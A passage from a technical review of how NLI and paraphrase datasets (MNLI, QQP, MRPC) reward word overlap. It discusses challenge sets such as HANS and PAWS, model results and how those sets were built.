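The 261 counterexamples make up one in 1,500 training pairs, and a model may learn little about overlap even from these. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing negation means contradiction, while still treating overlap as a sign of entailment everywhere else. The other 128 counterexamples, about one in 3,000 training pairs, don't have this cue.

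McCoy and colleagues suspect this skew comes from how crowd workers write hypotheses. No overlap filter produced it. Workers can easily write an entailed sentence by leaving something out of the premise, but a sentence that does not follow usually needs new material, so they probably produce the pattern without meaning to. Harvesting is therefore only one way a dataset can come to reward overlap.

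Tu and colleagues found more full-overlap counterexamples, 727 in MNLI and 247 in QQP, perhaps because the studies split the text into words differently. The 727 in MNLI are still less than 0.2 percent of the dataset.

They also tested whether so few pairs matter. They sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed them from the top down before fine-tuning. Accuracy on HANS, a challenge set of full-overlap pairs, fell as they removed more pairs, and with 6.4 percent removed, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect, so the models had evidently been learning from the few counterexamples.

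The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on what kind they are. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 pairs from each challenge set, all the models quickly reached 100 percent on HANS, whose sentences come from templates. The models had difficulty reaching 90 percent on the Quora part of PAWS, which has longer and more varied sentences. Two hundred varied counterexamples in QQP may therefore teach a model less than 200 simple ones would.

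Rajaee and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result. They trained a model on MNLI, then trained it further on 66,000 pairs that a bag-of-words model had failed to learn or had forgotten. Leaving the full-overlap counterexamples out of this further training made no notable difference. However, the first round of training had already included those pairs, so this is weaker evidence than Tu and colleagues' experiment, which removed them from the start.

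### What word matching earns

Lan and colleagues compared simple and complex methods on three paraphrase corpora. Besides MRPC and their own Twitter URL corpus, they used PIT-2015, which pairs tweets about the same trending topic. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct) with recall (the share of true paraphrases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

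A program that always answers "paraphrase" has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of paraphrases in the test set. On MRPC that share is 66.5 percent, so the program's F1 is 0.799. Lan and colleagues describe MRPC as close to 80 percent paraphrases, apparently mistaking the F1 for the share.

The overlap method in the table is logistic regression, a simple classifier, with 18 features that all measure shared runs of one to three words. The deep network has 19 layers and compares the words of the two sentences pair by pair.

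| Test set | Paraphrases | Always "paraphrase" | N-gram overlap | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 66.5% | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| PIT-2015 | 20.9% | 0.346 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| Twitter URL | 19.5% | 0.327 | 0.683 | 0.749 |

The deep network beats the overlap features by only 0.005 on MRPC, but by 0.022 on PIT-2015 and 0.066 on the Twitter URL corpus. On PIT-2015, a model designed for tweets beat both, with 0.721.

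Overlap features help much less on MRPC than on the two Twitter corpora. In the table, they improve on the score for always answering "paraphrase" by only 0.03 on MRPC, but by 0.30 and 0.36 on the Twitter corpora. MRPC's scores are close together mainly because that constant answer already does well and nothing tested in 2017 did much better. BERT later did much better. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* reports an F1 of 0.880 for BERT on MRPC, against 0.795 for a bag-of-words model, which is no better than the constant answer.

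The accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study of selection bias allow a comparison with NLI. They compared an LSTM with a surface classifier that used 15 features, including the percentage of shared words, an n-gram matching score and the difference in length.

| Dataset | Most common label | Surface features | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 66.5% | 73.9% | 70.6% |
| QQP (balanced test set) | 50.0% | 68.2% | 82.6% |
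| MNLI (matched) | 35.6% | 44.9% | 66.9% |

On MRPC the surface features beat the LSTM. On QQP they achieve a little over half of the LSTM's improvement over always predicting the most common label, and on MNLI a little under a third. MNLI has three labels, and overlap probably does little to separate neutral pairs from contradictions.

### Overlap by label, and the pairs where it misleads

The average overlap for each label helps explain these scores. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022) measured it as mean Jaccard similarity in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*.

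| Corpus | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 56.0% | 42.6% |
| Twitter URL | 29.3% | 7.7% |
| PAWS, Quora questions | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| PAWS, Wikipedia sentences | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The Twitter URL corpus has much less overlap than MRPC, yet overlap separates its labels better, so word matching can still predict labels in a dataset with low average overlap. It is less clear whether overlap is a shortcut there, because Lan and colleagues matched tweets by the links in them, and the difference in overlap between the labels may largely reflect how people repeat news on Twitter. In PAWS, overlap is almost the same for both labels, as its builders intended.

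Peinelt, Liakata and Nguyen (2019), in *Aiming beyond the Obvious*, sorted pairs by whether overlap predicts the right label. They measured the distance between the word distributions of the two texts in each pair and split each dataset at the median distance. Paraphrases in the more similar half are "obvious", as are non-paraphrases in the less similar half. "What is meant by 'e' in mathematics?" and "what is meant by mathematics?" are a non-obvious pair, since they share most of their words but have different meanings.

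If overlap were unrelated to the label, half of all pairs would be obvious, whatever the balance of labels. Peinelt and colleagues found that 66 percent of pairs were obvious in QQP and 65 percent in MRPC. They then rescored systems entered in a 2017 competition on matching forum questions. KeLP, one of the leading systems on question paraphrases, identified 92 percent of the obvious paraphrases but 63 percent of the others. It correctly rejected 83 percent of the obvious non-paraphrases and 43 percent of the others.

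Part of the drop may come from debatable labels, which can make a system lose points even if it doesn't rely on overlap. When the three researchers labelled 100 QQP pairs, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.64 on the obvious paraphrases but only about 0.09 on each of the two kinds of non-obvious pair, though the sample had just 31 non-obvious pairs.

By this measure, QQP has 94,632 non-duplicates in its more similar half. Its shortage of counterexamples is at the extreme, among pairs with the same words. Rajaee and colleagues also found errors concentrated at the highest overlap when they fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs, grouped by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise.

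| Share of hypothesis words in premise | Accuracy on entailment | Accuracy on non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

A difference of one word from full overlap can raise accuracy on non-entailment from 13 to 83 percent. At the lowest overlap, BERT misses more than a third of the entailments. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, and it covers a wider range of overlap levels than the better-known bias at full overlap. So a claim that overlap is a shortcut in a dataset should specify the level of overlap and the label.

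### Cues that can be mistaken for overlap

A model can also do well for reasons unrelated to overlap, or only partly related to it, and the remedies differ.

**Hypothesis-only cues** are features of the hypothesis that predict the NLI label without the premise. In SNLI, for example, the word "nobody" nearly always appears with the contradiction label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) gave single-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. Words associated with contradiction in the dataset raised the predicted probability of that label by an average of 12.5 percentage points compared with words without that association. Overlap cannot be the cause, since the inputs had no second sentence. Hiding the premise is therefore a simple way to separate hypothesis-only cues from overlap.

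**Length difference** is harder to separate from overlap. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Length Divergence Bias of Textual Matching Models*, define it as

Δ = |L₁ − L₂| / min(L₁, L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of words in the two texts. Lengths of 10 and 22 words give Δ = 1.2. In QQP and the Twitter URL corpus, the share of paraphrases falls as Δ rises. But the length difference also limits overlap. If neither sentence repeats a word, their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 1/(1 + Δ), which is 0.45 in this example.

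Jiang and colleagues divided the test pairs into four groups by Δ and removed pairs until each group had the same ratio of paraphrases to non-paraphrases. The scores of four models on QQP and the Twitter URL corpus fell by at most about 1.5 points, so length alone seems to contribute little on these two datasets. The experiment did not hold overlap constant, so overlap may explain part of this small drop.

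A classifier can reach 79.6 percent on QQP from sentence frequency alone, without reading the questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried the three frequency counts one at a time, and a classifier using only the number of questions paired with both members of a pair reached 79.7 percent. Rewording every question would change the overlap but not this count, so overlap and sentence frequency are separate cues in principle.

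**Test items seen in training** can raise scores because a model that has memorized a pair and its label does not need a rule about word overlap. Testing the model on new pairs of the same kind separates the two explanations, since an overlap rule will work as well on those as on the old ones and a memorized answer will not. QQP is a difficult case because the same question can occur in many pairs. Zhang and colleagues computed their frequency counts over the whole dataset, including the test pairs, so their classifier used information about the test set, though not its labels.

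### Is every single-feature correlation spurious?

The test above assumes that some of the link between overlap and meaning is legitimate. Gardner and colleagues are stricter, arguing that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two labels, this means P(label | feature) must be 0.5 for every feature. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but competent readers do not decide on that word alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

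They model a biased dataset as the work of someone who draws examples from an unbiased source and sometimes throws one back. If the person rejects examples that have the feature and the "wrong" label with probability r, then among the examples with that feature the favoured label has probability

P = 1 / (2 − r)

The formula gives 0.5 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. In QQP, 80 percent of same-word pairs are paraphrases, which corresponds to r = 0.75, as if three quarters of the counterexamples had been discarded. This assumes that half of all same-word pairs in an unbiased source would be non-paraphrases. Gardner and colleagues mostly treat individual words as features, and note only that one might also want to control for more complex features.

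Their statistical test measures how far an observed share p̂ lies from the expected share p₀, given n occurrences of the feature:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

With a cutoff of z = 5 and two balanced labels, a word that occurs 100 times fails the test if 75 percent of its examples have one label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times fails at 52.5 percent. Larger datasets therefore have more detectable artifacts. In SNLI, these include even "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label.

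Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that this puts very different features in one class. A feature's probability of necessity for a label is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without that label would produce the label. The director's name in a film review scores low on both. They argue that overlap is largely necessary but not sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but if "guard" replaces "doctor" in the hypothesis, the entailment no longer holds. A model should therefore use overlap, and goes wrong only when it ignores everything else.

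They supported this with an experiment on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained it only on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with the labels balanced so that overlap did not predict the label, and it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailment. When they repeated the procedure with an artificial cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly depended on whether the marks were there. They suggest that entailments with little overlap require different knowledge, for example that northern Canada is cold, which balancing the labels cannot supply.

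A weakness in the argument for necessity is that replacing "doctor" with "guard" changes who was paid as well as lowering the overlap. Replacing "the actor" with "an actor" also lowers the overlap, as Joshi and colleagues point out, but the entailment survives. They rate overlap as necessary because a randomly chosen replacement is unlikely to be a synonym. The label depends on whether the meanings match, and shared words are good but imperfect evidence of that. The experiment does show that low-overlap pairs are a different problem for the model, whether or not overlap counts as necessary.

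*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows why Gardner and colleagues, who care about prediction, and Joshi and colleagues, who care about the effect of a change, can disagree without either making an error. A feature can predict the label even if changing it would never change the label, as when reviewers of pizza happen to be happier than reviewers of sushi. A feature can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. If exactly half of all positive reviews and half of all negative reviews use a negated verb, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment alone, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein adds that nearly every feature will correlate with the label in realistic data, so deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

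*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much discards meaningful signal. For overlap, the right amount of balancing depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built to classify film reviews accurately should use the word "amazing", and object only when the aim is to measure understanding. By the same reasoning, overlap should not help predict the label in a test of whether models notice word order, but a program that finds duplicate questions on Quora would be worse if it ignored overlap.

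## HANS: entailment pairs where overlap misleads

MNLI has very few pairs in which overlap points to the wrong label, so researchers testing whether a model relies on overlap have to write such pairs themselves. The best-known collection is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues published in July 2019. Two other groups had tried simpler tests the year before.

### Two tests from 2018

In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) built entailment pairs from comparisons. The premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails a copy of itself and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". Both hypotheses contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model can get at most half of such pairs right. Two other types of pair use "less" and "not" in the same way, and the three types total about 44,000 pairs.

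InferSent, a neural network that condenses each sentence into a list of numbers before comparing the two, scored 84.8 percent on SNLI but 50.4 percent on the pairs with identical words, most of which it labeled as entailments. This labeling has some basis in SNLI, where 50.8 percent of the 1,000 pairs with the highest overlap are entailments and only 8.5 percent are contradictions. The other 40.7 percent are neutral, so high overlap in SNLI is better evidence against contradiction than for entailment.

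Dasgupta and colleagues then retrained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparisons. It got almost every test comparison right and still scored 85.0 percent on SNLI. The network could therefore learn to use word order in comparisons, but had not done so from SNLI alone. When they instead trained the finished SNLI model further on comparisons alone, its SNLI accuracy fell to 56.4 percent.

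In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sampled the errors of a strong MNLI model and attributed 29 percent of them to word overlap. In some cases, the model had labeled unrelated pairs that shared many words as entailment. In others, it had labeled entailments with few shared words as neutral. To test for the second kind of error, the researchers added the phrase "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The phrase leaves the correct label unchanged but adds words that the premise usually lacks.

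All six models tested lost accuracy, by between 10 and 27 points on the matched set, and false "neutral" answers made up a larger share of their errors. For one model, that share rose from 33 to 85 percent. Human annotators agreed with the original label 91 percent of the time on a sample of the altered pairs, so the phrase did not confuse people much.

However, lower overlap may not explain the whole drop. In another test, Naik and colleagues added the same phrase five times to the premise instead, which cannot reduce the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. Three of the six models did worse on this test than on the first, so the strangeness of the added text probably causes some of the drop in both.

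### Three nested heuristics

HANS stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. McCoy and colleagues chose three heuristics, which are rules of thumb that a model might apply instead of working out what follows from the premise.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
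| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit it contains | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

These are the three categories that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI. Each contains the next, because a complete grammatical unit is an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run is made of the premise's words. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will get all three pairs in the table wrong. One that follows only the constituent heuristic will get the first two right, because their hypotheses are not complete grammatical units of their premises. For example, "The actor danced" is not a unit of its premise because the subject of "danced" is "the doctor near the actor".

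McCoy and colleagues kept the categories separate by ensuring that no example written for a broader heuristic also fell under a narrower one. For instance, the hypothesis in a lexical overlap example is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

McCoy et al. chose the three heuristics in HANS partly because each suits a different way of representing sentences. A model that ignores word order might well adopt the lexical overlap heuristic. The subsequence heuristic would suit a network that reads words from left to right, and the constituent heuristic would suit one that builds up a sentence from its grammatical parts.

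### Templates and controls

HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five for which the heuristic gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for words, such as "The [noun] by the [noun] [verb]", which produces "The lawyer by the actor ran". That sentence does not entail "The actor ran". Each of the thirty templates produced 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. Half are entailments, so a model that always follows the heuristics scores 50 percent, as does a program that always answers "entailment".

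The templates let McCoy and colleagues rule out some other explanations for a failure. If a premise about a student reading a book were paired with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because it is absurd. They therefore used a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb, or a plausible object for every verb that takes one.

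HANS also uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern the test requires. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model whose training data contained "believed" only with a simple object, as in "I believed the man", could hardly be expected to predict that.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, rather than MNLI's three, because McCoy and colleagues found it hard to say whether many of their pairs were neutral or contradictory. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" does not entail "The actor helped the judge." The pair could be neutral, because the actor may have helped the judge too, or contradictory, because the premise usually implies that the help went one way.

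The tested models still chose among three labels, and the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Adding the two probabilities or merging the labels before training made little difference. According to *Generalization in NLI* (2021), this conversion biases random guessing towards non-entailment. Guessing evenly among the three labels would be right on about 67 percent of the non-entailed pairs, so very low scores on those pairs are further below chance than the usual 50 percent baseline suggests.

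### Four models trained on MNLI

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI:

- DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words in the premise to words in the hypothesis and ignores their order.
- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) reads each sentence in order with a type of LSTM.
- SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure, and combines phrases accordingly.
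- BERT was the strongest of the four on MNLI, and the only one with earlier training on a large body of ordinary text.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailed pairs | Non-entailed, lexical overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
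| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models were nearly perfect when the heuristics gave the right answer, and nine of their twelve scores on non-entailed pairs were below 10 percent. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, but its average of about 55 percent over the whole of HANS would look like guessing without the breakdown by label.

The result has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6 percent on MNLI but 52.4 percent on HANS. It scored 9.5 percent on the non-entailed overlap pairs, though this score varied widely between training runs.

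BERT's failures were uneven. The next table has one example from each of the fifteen non-entailment templates, with BERT's accuracy on that template.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
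| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
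| | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
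| | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |

BERT's 39 percent accuracy on conjunctions is weak evidence of understanding, because it also got only 77 percent of the matching entailed pairs right, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors". It therefore answered "non-entailment" for 39 percent of the pairs where that was right and 23 percent of those where it was wrong. Its 50 percent accuracy on clauses after words like "unless" is better evidence, because it correctly labeled every corresponding entailed pair with words like "because".

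### What the differences between models suggest

DA was bound to fail on word order because it is a bag-of-words model. ESIM can represent word order but did no better, so that ability was not enough.

SPINN did a little better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs. Because all three models were trained on MNLI, McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that SPINN's use of grammatical structure helped it learn from that evidence. The subsequence pairs may suit SPINN because their hypotheses cut across the phrases in its parse tree.

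But SPINN also had the lowest accuracy on MNLI and on the entailed constituent pairs, so some of its advantage may come from answering "entailment" less often. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) finds that a model that avoids the constituent heuristic is likely to do badly on MNLI and on most other diagnostic sets, and conjectures that such models fail to learn syntax. Models that avoid the lexical overlap heuristic, by contrast, tend to do better on MNLI. A gain on HANS's constituent pairs is therefore weaker evidence of better language understanding than a gain on its overlap pairs.

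The most revealing result is BERT's score of 0 percent on subject-object swaps. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yoav Goldberg that found the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. They think fine-tuning on MNLI, which is much smaller than BERT's original training data, is unlikely to have removed this knowledge. If they are right, BERT could represent who did what to whom but had not learned from MNLI that this matters for entailment.

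BERT beat the other models on the overlap pairs, but it had also been trained on far more text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of its architecture from the effect of the extra text.

### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

If the models fail mostly because of their training data, changing that data should help. McCoy and colleagues retrained each model on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs, about 8 percent of MNLI's size. The new pairs came from the same thirty templates as HANS but included none of its examples.

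BERT and ESIM then scored almost 100 percent on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90 percent. DA reached 100 percent on the non-entailed constituent pairs, where single words such as "unless" and "probably" indicate the answer. It scored only 26 percent on the non-entailed overlap pairs, many of which require a model to use word order.

| Model | MNLI accuracy, trained on MNLI | MNLI accuracy, trained with HANS-like pairs |
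|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| DA | 72.4% | 66.0% |

Training on the extra pairs did not lower MNLI accuracy for BERT or ESIM. DA's accuracy fell by more than six points, perhaps because DA ignores word order and so was trained on conflicting labels for pairs it represents identically.

A model could do well after this training by memorizing the thirty templates. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six templates out of the added pairs and then tested the model on those six. The table gives some of BERT's results.

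| Template left out | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | Trained with the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Sentence with "probably" or similar | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Sentence with "certainly" or similar | Entailment | 100% | 96% |
| Clause after "unless" or similar | Non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after "because" or similar | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
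| Passive premise, roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| Passive premise, roles kept | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

The adverb results show real transfer. The added pairs included neither adverb template, yet BERT came to reject most of the "probably" sentences while still accepting the "certainly" ones. With the clauses, it merely changed its answer, rejecting what follows "because" almost as reliably as what follows "unless".

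BERT did worst on passives. When the added pairs included only passives that do not entail the hypothesis, BERT labeled every entailing passive as non-entailment. When they included only entailing passives, it made the opposite mistake. It had apparently learned which label goes with a passive premise and ignored who did what.

As a rough average over all thirty templates, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 12 percent after training on MNLI alone to 56 percent after training with added data that left out the tested templates. On entailed pairs it fell from 98 to 73 percent. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 55 to 64 percent, far below the near-perfect scores BERT reached when it had seen every template.

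McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on the comparisons written by Dasgupta and colleagues. These have a different vocabulary from HANS, include many implausible sentences and use a grammatical construction that HANS lacks. BERT trained on MNLI alone got all the entailed comparisons right, but only 28 percent of the short non-entailed ones and 26 percent of the long ones. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data raised these figures to 73 and 33 percent, and BERT still got all the entailed ones right. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the long comparisons improved less because most sentences in HANS are short. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) responds to this limit by drawing its extra training pairs from a corpus instead of from HANS-style templates.

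### Hard items and debatable labels

Low model scores on HANS would mean less if people also found the pairs hard. McCoy and colleagues gave 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 57 HANS pairs and ten easy control pairs each. They kept only the 95 who got every control right, and these workers averaged 76 percent on HANS. In another study, Mechanical Turk workers averaged 92 percent on MNLI pairs. Three linguists who did not know HANS averaged 97 percent on HANS pairs.

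HANS is harder than MNLI for people without training in linguistics. Some of its sentences, called garden-path sentences, lead readers into a wrong first interpretation. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a report on a language model with 530 billion parameters, also lists garden-path sentences among the hardest HANS items and says they often confuse people.

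Difficulty does not explain the models' results, however, because the human errors had a different pattern. The workers scored 75 percent on entailed pairs and 77 percent on non-entailed ones, while BERT scored 98 and 12 percent. If the workers had been following the heuristics, their errors would have been concentrated on the non-entailed pairs. Their similar scores on both kinds of pair mean that people don't use the heuristics throughout the dataset, though they may sometimes use one on particular templates, as the violin sentence suggests.

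Some labels could also be wrong or debatable. Ambiguity is common in NLI data, and *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) cites an estimate that 20 percent of examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" removes the most obvious source of doubt in HANS, and the linguists' 97 percent score suggests that little remains. But each linguist saw only one example from each of 114 categories, so a few categories with doubtful labels could have gone unnoticed. Even if every disagreement between the workers and the official labels were due to a wrong label, at most a quarter of the items would be in question, which is too few to explain why BERT got 88 percent of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

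### Do templates test only templates?

HANS's sentences are short and artificial, and they all follow a few patterns. Real counterexamples are more varied. In one from MNLI's training data, the premise is about Enron executives who "were free to exercise their stock options", and the hypothesis is that they were free to exercise. Dropping the object changes the meaning of "exercise". HANS has a template that also drops the object, as in "The author read the book" and "The author read", but there the hypothesis follows. A model could learn that template and still get the Enron pair wrong.

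Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested whether the failure occurs on less artificial sentences. They took MNLI sentences with verbs like "lend" and had crowd workers replace some of the phrases. In one resulting premise, allies promise to lend Italy some of their land. The entailed hypothesis was that they promised to lend the land to Italy, and the contradictory one, which left out the land, was that they promised to lend Italy itself. BERT trained on MNLI correctly labeled 99.9 percent of the entailed pairs but only 2.3 percent of the contradictory ones, similar to its results on HANS. On the longest and most complex sentences, its accuracy on contradictions was 0.4 percent.

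Training BERT on up to 4,000 of these pairs also raised its accuracy on contradictions to about 90 percent, even though the test sentences came from templates it had not seen. When Rozen and colleagues varied the training data, BERT handled new verbs well, but training on sentences of fewer than 16 words prepared it poorly for sentences of more than 25 words with a deeper grammatical structure. This agrees with the results on short and long comparisons. A model can learn more than the particular words in a set of templates, but it may not do well on sentences with a different structure.

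Joshi and colleagues object that HANS tests more than overlap. Its non-entailed pairs require a model to understand passives and adverbs such as "probably", which they say are rare in MNLI. The control on verbs does not address this, because it ensures only that the model has seen each verb in the relevant pattern. They compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

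| Model | Non-entailed HANS pairs | Non-entailed high-overlap MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

By this comparison, HANS greatly overstates how often overlap misleads a model on data like MNLI. But the MNLI subset includes pairs whose hypothesis has a word or two missing from the premise, while every HANS pair has full overlap. The difference matters because, on the SNLI pairs that Rajaee and colleagues tested, BERT's accuracy on non-entailment dropped sharply only at full overlap, to about the same level as on HANS. Crowd workers wrote those SNLI hypotheses without templates, so HANS's unusual constructions cannot be the only cause of BERT's failure at full overlap.

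## PAWS: paraphrase pairs built from the same words

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is the counterpart of HANS for paraphrase identification, with sentences taken from Quora questions and Wikipedia articles. Because QQP has so few pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, Zhang and colleagues at Google made their own by swapping words within a sentence, which usually changes its meaning. They also translated sentences into German and back, which usually preserves the meaning.

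### Swapping words

The swapping method works on one sentence at a time.

1. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech. A second program looks for names of people, places and organizations, and where it is more than 95 percent confident, its label replaces the part of speech. "New York" then counts as a single location.
2. The sequence of labels becomes a template with one slot for each word or name.
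3. A search program refills the slots from left to right. Each slot accepts only items from the original sentence that have the right label, and the program uses each item once, so the new sentence has exactly the same words as the old one.
4. A language model trained on a billion words estimates how likely each partial sentence is. At every slot the program keeps the 100 likeliest versions and drops the rest, a procedure called beam search.
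5. The best complete sentence other than the original goes forward if it is fluent enough.

The fluency threshold compares the log-probabilities that the language model gives to the original sentence s and the new sentence s′:

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0

If these are natural logarithms, the new sentence can be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold by hand. Only about 3 percent of source sentences produced a usable swap.

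The template for "Can a bad person become good?" has only one repeated label, the adjective, so the only other way to fill its slots is "Can a good person become bad?"

Swapping mostly produces non-paraphrases because the template keeps the grammar fixed while words trade roles. In "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched", exchanging the names changes who gets punched. Rewordings that keep the meaning often move a whole phrase, as when "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" becomes "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". The swapping method cannot produce these because they change the order of the labels. Swapping can keep the meaning in a list, by turning "A and B" into "B and A", but there were so many of these cases that Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that removed 99 percent of them. Human raters later judged 67 percent of the Quora swaps and 88 percent of the Wikipedia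 swaps to be non-paraphrases.

### Translating into German and back

In the second method, one system translated a sentence into German in five ways, and another translated each German version back into English in five ways, giving up to 25 new versions of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues chose German because the translations were good and it led to more reordering than other languages.

PAWS kept a new version of a sentence only if its word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original. Swapped pairs always score 1.0. One accepted pair replaces "formed" with "founded" in "Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians". Nine of the ten words are the same, so the similarity is exactly 0.9 if punctuation does not count. The threshold therefore allows one replaced word in a sentence of ten different words and two in a sentence of twenty.

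PAWS measures reordering by matching each word in one sentence to the same word in the other and counting how many pairs of matches cross. The share that cross is the inversion rate. In the paper's example, six matched words form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, of which nine cross, so the rate is 9/15 = 0.6. When a word occurs more than once, the method matches its first occurrence in one sentence with its first in the other, and its second with its second. In the sentence about the tour of Australia, this matches the "in" of "in Australia" with the "In" of "In 1953". The eight matched words form 28 pairs, of which 11 cross, so the rate is 0.39.

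Zhang and colleagues sampled the back-translations so that at least half had an inversion rate above 0.02. This requirement is easy to meet, since moving one word past four others is enough in a sentence with 20 matched words.

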